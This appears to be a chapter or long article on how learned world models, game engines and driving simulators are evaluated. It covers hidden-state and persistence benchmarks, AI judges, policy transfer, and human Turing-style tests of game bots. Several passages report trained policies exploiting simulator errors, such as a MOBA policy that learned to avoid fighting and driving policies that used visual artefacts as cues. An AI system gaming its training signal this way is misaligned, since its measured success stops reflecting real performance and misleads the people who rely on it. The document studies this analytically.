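Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *State World Models*, designed a test for this problem with 50 pairs of cases. The two cases in a pair have the same first frame, action and rules, but differ in one hidden fact that calls for a different ending. An engine passes a pair only if it produces both required endings.

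The picture doesn't show the hidden fact, but the researchers state it in the written prompt, along with the rule that applies. The engine only has to work out what follows and draw it, without remembering or guessing whether the player picked up a key, so the results are more striking.

Of the 11 video models that Zhang and colleagues tested this way, MiniMax-H3 and Wan2.2 tied for the best score, with both endings right in 32% of pairs. MiniMax-H3 drew the right ending in 66 of its 100 clips, so judging clips singly would have given it a respectable-looking 66%. The 16 pairs it passed account for 32 of those correct clips, which leaves 34 for the 34 pairs it failed. A failed pair can contain at most one correct clip, so each must contain exactly one. The researchers also report that the model's two endings differed in only 32% of pairs. In the other 68%, then, it drew the same ending twice,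 regardless of the hidden fact, and was right once by default.

Zhang and colleagues then added the required ending to the prompt, and MiniMax-H3's score rose from 32% to 64%. Many of its earlier failures evidently came from not inferring the ending from the rule. But it still failed more than a third of the pairs when the prompt stated the ending, so it also had trouble drawing the right event.

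They then placed the same model, with its weights unchanged, inside a program called the Stateful Harness. Ordinary code keeps a record of the hidden facts, applies the rules to the player's action, and sends the video model a detailed script of what to show. With the harness, MiniMax-H3 passed 92% of pairs, up from 32%. The test used only 50 pairs, but the 95% intervals are still far apart, at about 81% to 97% with the harness and 21% to 46% without it.

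The 92% result shows that a video model can reliably draw outcomes computed by a program. It isn't evidence that the model learned any rules, because the program works out each ending from the same rules that define the right answer. It is also weak evidence that keeping state outside the model helps. The prompt in the 64% condition already gave the correct ending, so the further 28 points probably come from the more detailed script. A record of hidden facts should matter most over many turns, but each of these cases has only one action.

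Under a stricter count, a pair also fails if the forbidden ending appears at any point in either clip. MiniMax-H3 then passed only 4% of pairs when told the endings, because the forbidden ending appeared in 70% of its clips. It passed 90% inside the harness. Another model, HY-WorldPlay, avoided the forbidden ending in 94% of clips but passed no pairs, because it rarely produced the required event.

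### Looking away and coming back

Persistence is easier to check with two players, because one player's view can expose errors in the other's. In the persistence test of *MultiWorldBench* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses the block-building game *Minecraft*, one player places or destroys a block at the centre of a marked cross, and the other then returns to look at it. The 50 cases differ in surroundings, material and whether the block is placed or destroyed. An engine passes only if the change appears in the first player's view and is still there when the second player arrives.

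The researchers tested two multiplayer engines, Gamma-World and Solaris, and a single-player version of Solaris. They also ran the same tests on the real game. The table gives four of their ten measures and the overall average, all on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Real *Minecraft* | Gamma-World | Solaris | Solaris, single-player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One player's controls do not disturb the other's view | 93.89 | 48.35 | 40.79 | 41.01 |
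| Both views show the same change to a block | 86.67 | 36.67 | 32.50 | 8.33 |
| The change is still there for the returning player | 86.00 | 8.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| A building is the same one after a delay | 100.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average of all ten measures | 91.69 | 21.39 | 20.88 | 10.06 |

The delay in the building test is only 3.5 seconds, about as long as GameNGen's history. No engine brought back the same building in any of the 20 cases.

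Gamma-World scores 21.39 overall, against 91.69 for the real game. It averages 52.84 on the three measures of movement and 3.04 on the two measures of delayed return, so it follows the controls moderately well but has almost no memory. Two other measures both require the player to remove an obstacle and reveal a building, so an engine that fails at that step loses points on both. For these reasons, the overall scores don't mean that Gamma-World is about a quarter as good as the real game.

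The low persistence scores aren't entirely due to bad memory either. Xu and colleagues found that engines often moved too far, failed to carry out a command or used the wrong material, so some changes were missing or wrong from the start. Scoring only the cases in which the change first appeared correctly would separate memory failures from these earlier errors.

Turning back causes a similar difficulty. If an engine turns the camera 80 degrees when it should turn 90, it will show a different stretch of wall, and a simple comparison of frames will count this as forgetting. To reduce this problem, *WorldRoamBench* (Xu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the scene in three dimensions from the video, allowing for where the camera actually went. It tested more than ten engines on sequences lasting 10 to 60 seconds. As the sequences grew longer, picture quality declined and most engines followed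 the controls less accurately, but memory deteriorated most sharply.

Some things should also change while nobody is watching. If a player lights a candle and leaves the room, the candle should be shorter when the player returns. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (2026) tested this by interrupting the view of an ongoing process and checking whether the process had continued in the meantime. Video models succeeded less than 10% of the time, and those with a controllable camera almost never advanced the process. To fix this, the engine has to work out how much of the candle has burned. Storing more past frames would not be enough, because none of them shows the candle at its new length.

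Persistence is still unreliable in newer systems. Google released Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. According to *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026), the company acknowledges that objects and visual details can drift over time.

### Playing towards a goal

A researcher can also give a player a fixed goal and let the player choose how to reach it, which can vary between attempts. The engine fails if the player does everything right but can't finish. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) introduced the engine Dreamer 4 and compared it with earlier *Minecraft* engines by having a person try to build a 3-by-3 wall from planks. In the earlier engines, the item in the player's hand changed, and structures appeared that the player hadn't built.

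The wall is a good test because it requires the planks to stay in the player's hand, each plank to go where the player puts it, and the first plank to still be there when the player places the ninth. The test also doesn't need a matching recording from the real game, since anyone can see whether the wall is finished.

*PlayWorld* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses AI agents as the players, because people are slow and expensive testers, and gives them long-term objectives. (An unrelated 2026 robotics paper, also titled *PlayWorld*, trains a world model on robots' undirected play and uses it to predict how well robot policies will perform.) When an AI player fails, the fault may lie with the player rather than the generated game. If a real version of the game exists, having the same agent attempt the same objective there would help to identify the cause. Researchers can also train an agent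 inside the generated game and test whether its skill carries over to the real one.

### Whether to trust an AI judge

MechEval compares cells with the program's record, so nobody has to interpret a picture. In most of the video tests, an AI model answers questions about the clips, and its mistakes directly affect the scores.

Lin and colleagues used two models to judge the same *Street Fighter* clips, giving the video to Gemini 3.1 Pro and 24 frames from each clip to GPT-5.5. One engine, Matrix-Game 3.0, scored 48.7% with Gemini and 58.3% with GPT-5.5, but both judges put StatePlay 18.6 points ahead of ReactiveGWM. StatePlay's lead is therefore more trustworthy than any engine's exact score. GPT-5.5's agreement is useful because Gemini had helped to label the training clips. The researchers also ran each judge three times and got similar results, though this doesn't rule out errors that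 a judge repeats on every run.

For MultiWorldBench, Xu, Zhang and colleagues had people compare pairs of videos without telling them which system had made each one. The human and automatic rankings had an average correlation of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement. A high correlation was easier to reach because only four systems were ranked, and one was the real game, which came first on every automatic measure. The result supports the order of the systems but gives little evidence that the automatic judge was right about any particular clip.

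The real game's scores are more informative. *Minecraft* does not lose blocks between players' visits, yet its footage passed only 86% of the persistence test, so the missing 14 points must come from the testing procedure, perhaps from an obscured view or a mistaken judge. Gamma-World's 8% may be slightly too low for the same reason, but an error of this size can't explain the gap between 8% and 86%. Anyone testing a copy of an existing game could run the same check by testing the original too.

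Zhang and colleagues used a single model to score the pairs. It received three frames per second and the final frame, so it could miss a brief forbidden event. Because both clips in a pair had to be correct, a model that misjudged 5% of clips would misjudge at least one clip in almost 10% of pairs. The harness's true score could therefore be several points above or below 92%, but an error of that size is small compared with the gap between 92% and 32%. In a separate blind comparison with four of the unaided models, people preferred the harness's clips 98% of the time.

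### Leaving the rules to ordinary code

Even if the judge were perfect, a critic could object to the harness's score. If ordinary code decides whether the chest opens, the network has not learned the rule and should get no credit for following it. The critic is right about the network, which is much like Jones when he passes on the grandmasters' moves.

But a player needs the chest to stay locked and has no reason to care which component does this. A hybrid engine can be competent as a whole even if the network inside it is not, and it may be the better product. A designer can also change a rule by editing the code instead of retraining the network on new recordings.

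Purely generated worlds are not yet strong competition. Alexandre Moufarek of Google DeepMind said that Genie 3 was "not at all at a stage" where people could simply make a game with it (TechSpot, *Google's Genie 3 AI can generate playable worlds*). *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a 2026 survey by Luo, Li and colleagues, also counts persistent state in learned worlds among the less established abilities.

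Some hybrids learn the rules instead of leaving them to handwritten code. The Decoder's *Agora-1 turns the N64 classic GoldenEye into a playable AI simulation* describes an engine by the AI lab Odyssey that lets up to four people play a version of the 1997 shooter. One network updates a shared game state, and another turns that state into a picture for each player. The first network learned from the original game's internal state how the world changes, so if Agora-1 passed a test of mechanics, it would be a learned model that had applied the rules correctly. Odyssey says that earlier multiplayer systems, including Solaris, struggled when players lost sight of each other, which fits Solaris's results on MultiWorldBench. It is not yet known whether Agora-1 does better on the same cases. *PlayGen2* (2026) also gives its engine an explicit state, a 3D record of the world.

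Written rules cover only what their writer thought of. In the Stateful Harness, an AI coding agent writes the rules before play begins, and they stay fixed after that. If a player tries to burn the chest instead of unlocking it, the result depends on whether the rules cover fire. A network trained on many games might produce a sensible result, though the results on hidden facts give little reason to count on it.

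The picture can also contradict the record. If the video model draws an open chest when it should be locked under the rules, the harness records the inconsistency and keeps the chest locked, so the player sees an open chest but can't take anything out of it. The harness drew the required ending in 96% of its test clips. If every turn carried an independent 4% risk of a wrong ending, a game of 29 turns, the longest that Zhang and colleagues show, would have about a 69% chance of containing at least one. The record would still be correct, which is an advantage over GameNGen, where a wrong frame becomes part of the only history the engine has. But the harness starts each clip from the last frame of the previous one, so the open chest might stay on the screen for some time.

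## Testing whether skill learned in a generated world works outside it

The tests of rules and memory cover only what a researcher thought to check. Researchers can also test a learned simulator by using it. One way is to train a policy inside the simulator, move it to the real game or a real car, and count how often it succeeds. Another way is to score several finished policies in both the simulator and the real environment and see whether the results agree. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) treats training and evaluating policies as two uses of the same kind of model.

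Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic World Modeling* that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how its frames look, while a reinforcement-learning practitioner asks whether it improves performance at a task. The second test is not always possible. In *COMBAT*, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained an engine on the fighting game *Tekken 3* and gave it only the first player's button presses. The second fighter blocks and counterattacks even though nobody controls it. The researchers compared the damage and pace of the fights with those of real matches and asked people to assess the fighter's behaviour. But the fighter exists only in the generated video, so nobody can test whether it would win a real match.

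### How training finds a simulator's mistakes

Suppose a player has to reach an exit and can take a long route or a short one past a guard. In the real game, the long route works 80% of the time and the short one 10%. The simulator gets the long route right but makes one mistake: when the player turns the last corner, the guard has usually vanished. It therefore puts the short route's chance of success at 90%. Reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest predicted value,

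$$\hat a=\arg\max_a \hat V(a),\qquad \hat V(\text{long})=0.80,\quad \hat V(\text{short})=0.90,$$

so the trained policy takes the short route every time. Suppose also that the players in the training recordings took it once in 100 attempts.

| Who is playing | Success in the simulator | Success in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| Players who choose as in the recordings | 80.1% | 79.3% |
| The policy after training | 90% | 10% |

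Before training, the simulator looks accurate to within a percentage point because hardly anyone goes near the guard. Training then raises the score inside the simulator by about 10 points and lowers the real score by about 69.

The more routes there are to choose from, the more likely it is that at least one bad route will look excellent in the simulator. If there are 100 bad routes, and each has an independent 1% chance of looking excellent, the chance that at least one does is $1-0.99^{100}$, or 63%. Transfer is a stricter test than viewing because someone who watched one of these routes at random would have only a 1% chance of seeing such an error.

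A simulator error that makes a good move look useless is harder to notice than one that makes a bad move look useful, because the policy doesn't learn the good move and nothing odd appears on the screen.

Transfer can fail because the learning method is too weak, even if the simulator is good. Researchers can check for this by training with the same method in the real game. Successful transfer is also limited evidence, since it doesn't reveal errors in parts of the simulated world that the policy never uses.

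*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) recounts that David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a controller entirely inside a learned model in 2018 and saw it exploit the model's errors. They then made the model noisier, which made exploiting any single error less reliable. Many later systems simulate only 15 to 20 steps at a time, starting from real situations, so that errors have little time to build up.

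DIAMOND, which Eloi Alonso and colleagues published in 2024, learned Atari games this way inside a diffusion model. Their paper is subtitled *Visual Details Matter in Atari*. In these games, an enemy and a prize may differ by only a few pixels, and a policy trained in a model that confuses them could learn to steer into enemies. Agarwal and colleagues credit DIAMOND with state-of-the-art reinforcement-learning results and a playable simulation of *Counter-Strike*. However, DIAMOND kept collecting experience from the real games during training, which could correct errors in its model.

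### Learning Minecraft without playing it

Dreamer 4's policy learned *Minecraft* from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without interacting with the real game during training. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* describes three stages. The network first learned to predict the next frame, then to copy the players' actions and predict when they would earn a reward in any of 20 tasks. Finally, the policy practised in generated play, where the network's reward predictions scored it and a penalty kept it from straying too far from the copied behaviour.

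The researchers took two precautions to keep the simulator from showing success too often. They selected stretches of play in which someone completed a task for the copying stage, but left these out when training the frame prediction, because a model trained on too many successes will predict too many. They also hid the current task from the part of the network that predicts frames. Otherwise it might have drawn a diamond because the task was to find one, whatever the policy did.

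The policy then played 1,000 hour-long games of real *Minecraft*, each starting in a new random world with an empty inventory. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7% (seven games, with a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 1.4%). Experienced people need 20 minutes on average to find a diamond, so the policy is far below human level at the full task. The diamond figure alone understates its skill, though, because reaching a diamond takes some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions and the policy handled the earlier stages well.

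Dreamer 4's policy had higher success rates after practising in the simulator than before, especially on the harder items, and it reached them sooner. A policy built on Gemma 3, a general vision-language model, and trained only to copy the same recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games, but this comparison is less fair because that policy started from a different network. The simulator must have been accurate enough about tools and materials for the improvement from practice to carry over. Practice didn't teach the policy to plan the whole journey, because a fixed series of prompts set the next item to pursue during the test.

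The simulator still had obvious faults. Its memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed. But when a person tried 16 tasks inside it, 14 worked, compared with 5 in the large version of Oasis, an earlier engine. A policy can evidently learn useful skills in a simulated world that soon loses whatever is out of view, at least when the task seldom depends on memory.

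DreamerV3, its predecessor, found diamonds in every training run without any human recordings, over 100 million steps in the real game, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). Its record with diamonds is better, but it is weaker evidence about the simulator, because real play kept correcting the model's errors.

### A battle game won from only one side

Kieto trained a policy on much longer stretches of simulated play, in episodes of 1,400 ticks, or game steps. The game is a MOBA, or multiplayer online battle arena, in which two teams of five heroes fight over three lanes and try to destroy each other's base. The simulator predicts the position, health and other properties of 206 units rather than images, while hand-written rules handle a few matters such as when new units appear. After training, the policy controlled all five heroes of one team in the real game,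 against the trained network that comes with the game.

The policy won 421 of 600 games (70.2%) playing as radiant, one of the game's two sides, and none as dire, the other. The supplied opponent has the same imbalance when it plays itself, with radiant winning all 300 games. The game therefore favors radiant with this opponent, though Kieto doesn't identify the cause. The policy's 70% should be compared with the opponent's 100% from the same side, and by that standard the policy is the weaker player. It also takes more than twice as long to win. Still, playing as radiant isn't enough to win, since an untrained policy lost all 300 of its games on that side.

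Every player scores zero as dire, so those scores can't separate good players from bad ones. Survival time is more useful. As dire, the supplied network lasts about 2,270 ticks against itself, a random policy lasts 1,090, and Kieto's policy lasts 1,290. Kieto's policy is therefore poor on that side, but the imbalance between the sides hides this in the scores.

A good simulator was not enough to reach 70%. In earlier runs, the policy repeatedly improved until it won about 30 of 60 real radiant games, then fell to between 0 and 8 wins within four to six training updates. Nothing measured inside the simulator revealed these drops. In one of these runs, real wins had a correlation of only 0.23 with imagined reward and 0.16 with imagined deaths. Real kills and real deaths fell along with real wins, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.82. The policy was learning to stop fighting, because the simulator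 gave it too much reward for gathering experience safely and the reward penalised deaths.

Kieto measured the general pattern of the simulator's errors, beyond the one vanished guard in the worked example. The simulator predicted about the right number of tower falls on the recordings it learned from, but 1.79 times too many on the trained policy's own games. After 200 ticks, its health predictions were also worse than assuming that nothing had changed.

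Kieto made three changes. The simulator kept training on the policy's newest real games, an arrangement known as Dyna. The penalty for dying went. And training tied the policy to an "anchor", the version with the best record in real games so far, by adding

$$0.3\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{anchor}}\parallel\pi)$$

to the loss. The KL term grows as the current policy $\pi$ and the anchor $\pi_{\text{anchor}}$ give different probabilities to the same actions. A new policy replaced the anchor only if it won at least nine more of 300 radiant games on fresh random seeds.

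Kieto measured the repaired simulator's contribution by training the same starting policy in frozen copies of the old and repaired simulators. The policy won 49.0% of real radiant games after training in the old simulator and 58.2% after training in the repaired one, which had learned from the policy's games. The 95% interval for the difference is 3.5 to 14.7 percentage points. The rest of the improvement to 70% came from other parts of the procedure, which the experiment didn't separate.

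The policy was trained only in a simulator in the sense that no real game directly adjusted its weights. But the project played about 46,000 real games, most of them to decide which version to keep, and choosing a version this way inflates its score. One earlier policy won 45% of the games used for choosing and 34% of the games set aside for the final test. The 70.2% score comes entirely from games set aside in this way. It is still the score of the best of 13 policies that Kieto tried on the first such set, though a second set gave nearly the same result.

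### What the battle simulator left out

Kieto also started the simulator and the real game from the same state, gave both the same actions, and counted events over the next 64 ticks. The table compares these counts with how the policy and the supplied network play as radiant.

| Event | Simulated events for each real one | Trained policy in real games | Supplied network in real games |
|---|---|---|---|
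| Tower falls | 1.06 | Destroys 9.95 towers per game | Destroys 6.2 |
| Stuns | 0.17 | 7% of kills follow a stun | 26% |
| Heals | 0.91 | Each area heal reaches 0.13 allies | 0.83 |
| Hero deaths | 0.42 | 30.7 deaths and 9.4 kills per game | 30.0 deaths and 35.7 kills |

The number of simulated heals looks fine, but only 3% of them matched the timing of a real heal, so the policy had little chance to learn when healing helps. Simulated heroes also died less than half as often as they should have, which made reckless attacks look safer than they were. The policy's heroes spread out over the map and wear the other team down. Three or more are close together only 9% of the time, compared with 54% for the supplied network. They usually win from the Radiant side, though someone watching them scatter might conclude that they can't play.

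Kieto's explanation is that the policy learned the parts of the game that the simulator represents well. The match is suggestive, but two findings don't fit this explanation well. The policy already played this way before the simulator was trained on its games. It also uses its abilities about as often as the supplied network does, even though abilities fire twice as often in the simulator as in the real game. Kieto proposes testing the explanation directly by improving the simulator's stuns and deaths, or removing them from the real game, and seeing whether the policy's teamwork changes.

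### Learned simulators for driving

A self-driving company can't test tens of thousands of half-trained policies on public roads, so it has much more reason to rely on a learned simulator and much less opportunity to check it.

The clearest case of transfer to real cars comes from comma.ai, which develops the driver-assistance system openpilot. Its release notes, *openpilot 0.11*, describe a network trained on 2.5 million minutes of driving video. Given two seconds of past video and the car's movements, the network generates up to seven seconds of matching video from a narrow and a wide camera. It also receives a second of video from the end of that stretch, so it can output actions that lead there. The driving policy helps steer the simulated car and learns to predict those actions. In *openpilot 0.10*, a world model already supervised the policy, but the video still came from a simulator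 that shifted recorded images to a new viewpoint.

comma tested the new simulator by commanding the car to move a metre to one side and comparing the result with that of the older method, which follows such commands exactly. Another network measured whether the generated view moved as far as it should. These checks show how well the simulator follows the controls, but they don't cover how other drivers react to the car.

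The policy runs in customers' cars, and comma believes it is the first robotics agent shipped to users after training entirely in a learned simulation. As evidence from the road, the release notes report that users of a test version now prefer the mode in which the network controls speed to the system's conventional cruise control. This suggests that they find it usable, and is better evidence than a demonstration video. But people who install test versions are not typical drivers, and their choice of mode doesn't measure safety. The company used simulation to test how the car settles at a suitable highway speed. A count of driver interventions per mile under the old and new releases would have been more informative.

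The release notes also say that policies trained in hand-coded simulators learned to exploit visual artefacts. If distortion appears only when the simulated car has drifted, a policy could learn to use it as a cue to steer back, much as de Haan's hypothetical car used the dashboard light as a cue to brake. The distortion would be missing on the road. The company expects a policy to stop exploiting artefacts if it is smaller than the simulator. Its policy copies suggested actions instead of maximising a reward, which reduces the pressure to exploit errors. But small size seems a weak safeguard, because learning to exploit an error can take very little capacity.

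Researchers have also tried reinforcement learning. In *Long-Horizon Consistent and Interaction-Aware World Models for Multi-Style End-to-End Driving* (2026), a policy practised in 100,000 imagined episodes of three seconds each. The researchers then refined it in CARLA, a hand-coded driving simulator, and tested it there on 220 routes. Because of this refinement, the CARLA results don't isolate what the policy learned from imagined driving. The researchers also ran the policy on a small automated vehicle, a much easier setting than a car in traffic.

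Wayve, a British self-driving company, has put more emphasis on testing policies. Its *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025) presents a model that generates driving scenes from structured descriptions and from the internal representations of other networks, including a driving model. Wayve intends the model for training and evaluation. According to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, its successor, GAIA-3, has 15 billion parameters, twice as many as GAIA-2, and can alter a scene to create a dangerous situation or show it from a different vehicle's cameras.

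For GAIA-3, there is at least a claim about real drives. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports that simulated tests closely mirrored real driving results in early studies. EVMagz says that simulated performance aligned "more closely" with real driving in internal tests, which is a weaker claim because a poor match can improve and still be poor. Neither account gives a correlation, the number of policies or the number of miles. Both also say that five times fewer synthetic tests were discarded, but this measures how many generated scenes were usable and doesn't show that a policy's score predicts its driving. None of this is evidence that a policy trained in GAIA-3 drives better on the road.

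Waymo (2026) announced a model built on Genie 3 that generates camera images and matching lidar, the laser measurements its cars use to judge distance. Engineers can change the weather, the road layout or the car's own actions, and can turn dashcam footage into a simulation. Waymo's videos of a tornado, a flooded street and an elephant show that the model can produce such scenes. But the announcement includes no measurements of how closely the simulations match real drives, and no comparison of how a driving policy performs on the road with and without the model. The nearly 200 million driverless miles it mentions are a record of Waymo's whole system, so they don't show how accurate the model is or whether it improves driving.

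Waymo proposes using its simulator, among other uses, to test whether its car could safely have gone ahead when it yielded. The recording can't show this, because the other driver reacted to a car that yielded. NVIDIA describes a similar advantage for OmniDreams, its generative driving model, which can show a right turn at an intersection where the recorded car went straight. In both cases, the simulator is most useful where there is no recording to check it against, and the answer depends on how realistically the simulated traffic behaves.

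*The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a Stanford HAI policy brief, finds that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model in safety-critical use. A developer could supply some of the missing evidence by scoring several driving policies in its simulator, predicting how often each will need intervention on the road, and publishing the predictions beside the actual rates. Some of those policies should be trained in the simulator. Kieto's simulator predicted tower falls accurately until a policy had learned to play inside it, and a check that used only older policies would have missed the problem.

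## Testing with human judges whether an agent plays like a person

Researchers can check each frame of a generated *Doom* against the real game, but no program defines what a human player would do next, and two good players often do different things. Researchers therefore usually show judges an agent's play, often next to a person's, and ask which is human. The agent passes if the judges can't tell its play from a person's.

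Whether judges can tell an agent from a human player depends partly on how the researchers set up the test. Each choice in the table can change the result even if the agent stays the same.

| Choice | How it can help an agent pass | How it can make an agent fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judges watch a recording or play against the agent | Viewers can't block the agent's path to see how it reacts | Opponents can, and may expose a bot that repeats itself |
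| Expert or casual judges | Casual judges miss moves that a strong player would find odd | Casual judges may take an expert's technique for a machine's |
| Clip length | A few seconds may contain no revealing moment | A long clip gives judges time to notice a pattern |
| One player at a time or a pair | An agent judged alone benefits if judges call most players human | Small differences stand out next to a person |
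| Judges give reasons or only a verdict | Without reasons, researchers may not notice that judges relied on an irrelevant cue | Judges may look for faults that are easy to name, such as hitting a wall |
| Which humans serve as the reference | Clumsy human players make a clumsy agent look normal | Experts make an average agent look odd |

When judges pick the human from a pair, as in the GameNGen study, guessing is right 50% of the time. When they see one player at a time, an agent's score also depends on how readily they suspect a bot. A judge who can't tell agents from people could give every agent 100% by calling every player human, or 0% by calling every player a bot. An agent's score therefore means little without the score real people got from the same judges.

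### The BotPrize

The University of Texas at Austin's *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing's Centenary* (2012) describes the 2K BotPrize, a contest for bots in the shooting game *Unreal Tournament 2004*. Bots played against each other and about an equal number of people, and every player carried the usual weapons plus a "judging gun" for tagging opponents as human or bot. In 2012, the contest's fifth year, the bots UT^2 and MirrorBot each achieved a humanness rating of 52%, compared with an average of 40% for the human players, and shared the $7,000 first prize.

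UT^2's developers got their rating partly by limiting the bot's skill. One of them explains in TechSpot's *Custom UT2004 bots are more human than real-life players* that a bot evolved only to eliminate enemies will develop perfect aim, which isn't very human-like. The team made UT^2's aim worse during rapid movement and at long distances, then let it evolve to fight as well as it could within those limits. They also used recordings of human movement to help the bot get unstuck.

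Mihai Polceanu's MirrorBot copied the behaviour of other players, and his paper, *MirrorBot*, argues that this made the bot seem more human. An experiment in *Detecting Digital Chameleons* supports the idea. Pairs of people took a very simple Turing test, and when a computer agent mimicked them, they did significantly worse than chance at identifying the other human. Players may take familiar habits in an opponent as a sign that it is human.

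Gizmodo's *How did this game bot score higher than humans* objected that the human players should have scored 100%, so the judges had utterly failed. Perfect judges would indeed have rated people at 100%, while judges who couldn't tell people from bots would have rated both the same. These judges rated the winning bots as more human than the average person, which gives a d′ of about −0.3. The 50% line had no special meaning, since a bot rated at 45% would have missed it and still seemed more human than the average human player.

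### Judging recorded journeys

*Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues, 2021) used recorded videos instead of live matches and reduced the game to one task. In a modern 3D game, the player starts on an island, jumps across to the main map and runs to one of 16 possible goals. The researchers switched off attacks and special abilities. Seven people who knew the map well supplied 140 recordings.

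The team trained two agents by reinforcement learning. The "symbolic" agent received its position, the direction and distance of the goal, and a little information about depth. The "hybrid" agent also received a coarse depth image. The researchers expected this agent to be more human-like because the image was closer to what players see. Both agents learned to reach the goal reliably.

Sixty employees served as judges, and each watched six pairs of videos. Half compared people with the hybrid agent, and half compared people with the symbolic agent. They identified the human 84% of the time against the hybrid agent and 77% of the time against the symbolic agent, so both agents failed the test.

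Each judge also compared the two agents directly in four pairs of videos. The hybrid agent usually seemed more human, although it had been slightly easier to tell from a real person. The first group judged it more human 78% of the time and the second group 62%. Devlin and colleagues had matched the characteristics of the agents' videos across the two groups, and they suggest that the other videos in a session may have influenced the judges. The earlier difference between 84% and 77% was only just statistically significant, so the reversal may be partly chance. Still, a developer who compared only the two agents would have chosen the hybrid, but might have chosen the symbolic agent after comparing each with a person.

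### Classifiers in place of judges

Asking people to judge every new version of an agent is slow and expensive, so Devlin and colleagues trained six neural networks to classify recordings as human or machine. They labeled each training recording with its true source because they expected to have human judgments only for the final test. Some networks received the avatar's positions, and others video frames, a picture of the route from above, or a whole video compressed into one striped image.

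On new recordings, the classifiers identified the source correctly between 58.3% and 85.0% of the time. They agreed with the judges equally often on pairs of a person and an agent, but this doesn't show that they used the same evidence as the judges. The majority of judges had been right about every such pair, so a classifier agreed with them whenever it was right. The two best classifiers received only positions in the game, so they couldn't respond to the camera movements that a viewer sees.

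When both videos showed agents, all six classifiers agreed poorly with people, and some rankings ran opposite to people's. Developers therefore couldn't rely on these classifiers to check whether a new version of an agent looks more human than the previous one.

Devlin and colleagues also advise against rewarding an agent directly for fooling such a classifier, because the agent may learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes. The policies trained in learned simulators could likewise exploit the simulators' mistakes. A classifier that can question the agent, as Turing's judge could, may do better, but Devlin and colleagues didn't test one.

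### An agent that passed

In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) returned to the same game and two agents. They watched videos of the agents and found that the agents swung the camera wildly or turned suddenly, often ran into walls, and sometimes moved more slowly than expected. They then trained a new version of the hybrid agent with a small penalty for each of these faults, and let it turn by six different angles to each side instead of three.

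All three agents learned to reach the goal in about 12 seconds on average, so differences in skill can't explain differences in how human they looked. The judges were 192 workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 50 for each older agent and 92 for the new one. Each judge watched six pairs of videos and chose the video in each pair that "navigates more like a human would in the real world".

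The median judge was right 83% of the time about each of the older agents and 50% of the time about the new one. Milani and colleagues count an agent as passing if the 95% interval for the median judge's accuracy includes 50%, so only the new agent passed.

The rule can miss a small difference because each judge sees only six pairs, so a judge's accuracy can change only in steps of one sixth. If every judge had a 55% chance of being right on each pair, the median judge would still usually score three out of six. Milani and colleagues checked that the new agent's result didn't depend on its larger number of judges by repeatedly drawing samples of 50 from the 92.

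All the judges in a study saw the same six pairs, so adding judges gives a better measurement of those six journeys but little evidence about the agent's other journeys. The drop from 83% to 50% is still large, especially as the older agents had already failed with different judges in 2021. The new training clearly made the agent look more human, though it may not have removed every visible difference.

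The agent passed as human, but the judges only saw it navigate to a goal. In the full game, two teams of four fight each other, capture places and collect items, using 13 characters with different abilities. The test therefore didn't show how the agent would defend a teammate or when it would retreat.

The judges' experience with games made no measurable difference to their accuracy. Milani and colleagues suspect this is because almost everybody knows what walking and running look like, and they expect experience to matter in the full game. In *CogniPlay*, Rautureau and Piette (2025) raise a similar concern about less popular board games, where most available judges may be novices.

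The symbolic agent's videos lasted 8.3 seconds on average and the hybrid's 15.3 seconds. The shorter length made judges less certain, but the median judge was equally accurate with both sets of videos.

### What the judges looked for

Milani and colleagues also asked the judges to explain their choices, and sorted 395 of the explanations by the features they mentioned:

- smooth or jerky movement, including movement of the camera
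- whether the player seemed to have a goal
- awareness of the surroundings, such as staying on a path or collecting useful items
- avoiding or hitting obstacles
- similarity to how the judge would play
- a general feeling that the judge couldn't explain

Judges most often mentioned smoothness, awareness of the surroundings and a sense of purpose. Those who got at least five of six pairs right mentioned smoothness about as often as the others, but they more often described human movement as smooth. The others more often gave smoothness as a sign of a machine.

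The accurate judges did not necessarily understand people better. Many of the explanations concerned the jerky hybrid agent, so judges who expected people to move more smoothly than it did had an advantage. The same belief would have led to wrong answers about an agent that moved more smoothly than people do.

Judges also disagreed about how to interpret mistakes. One took running into objects as a sign of a machine, while another thought a player who bumped into a wall was probably a person who had briefly looked away. The disagreement was partly due to the question, which led some judges to imagine a real person running through the world and others to imagine someone playing a game. Milani and colleagues checked 53 explanations and found that 11 were clearly about playing a game, 2 about the real world, and 40 could have been about either.

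### Chess players who picked the human as the machine

*Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent* (Harini, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested LLAMIA, a chess player that combines a language model with Lc0, a strong chess engine. When the language model consults the engine about a position, it receives a written summary of the engine's preferred moves and a set of numbers derived from the engine's internal activity. A variant, LLAMIA-Verb, receives only the written summary.

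The researchers recruited 14 players from university chess clubs, all rated at least 1700, and first tested how well they could spot bots in 20 recorded segments of play. The 12 who got at least 14 right went on to the main study. Each judge watched ten replays of five moves by each side, without openings or clock times, and said which player was the AI. When both players were human, the judges could answer "neither", and they did so 83% of the time.

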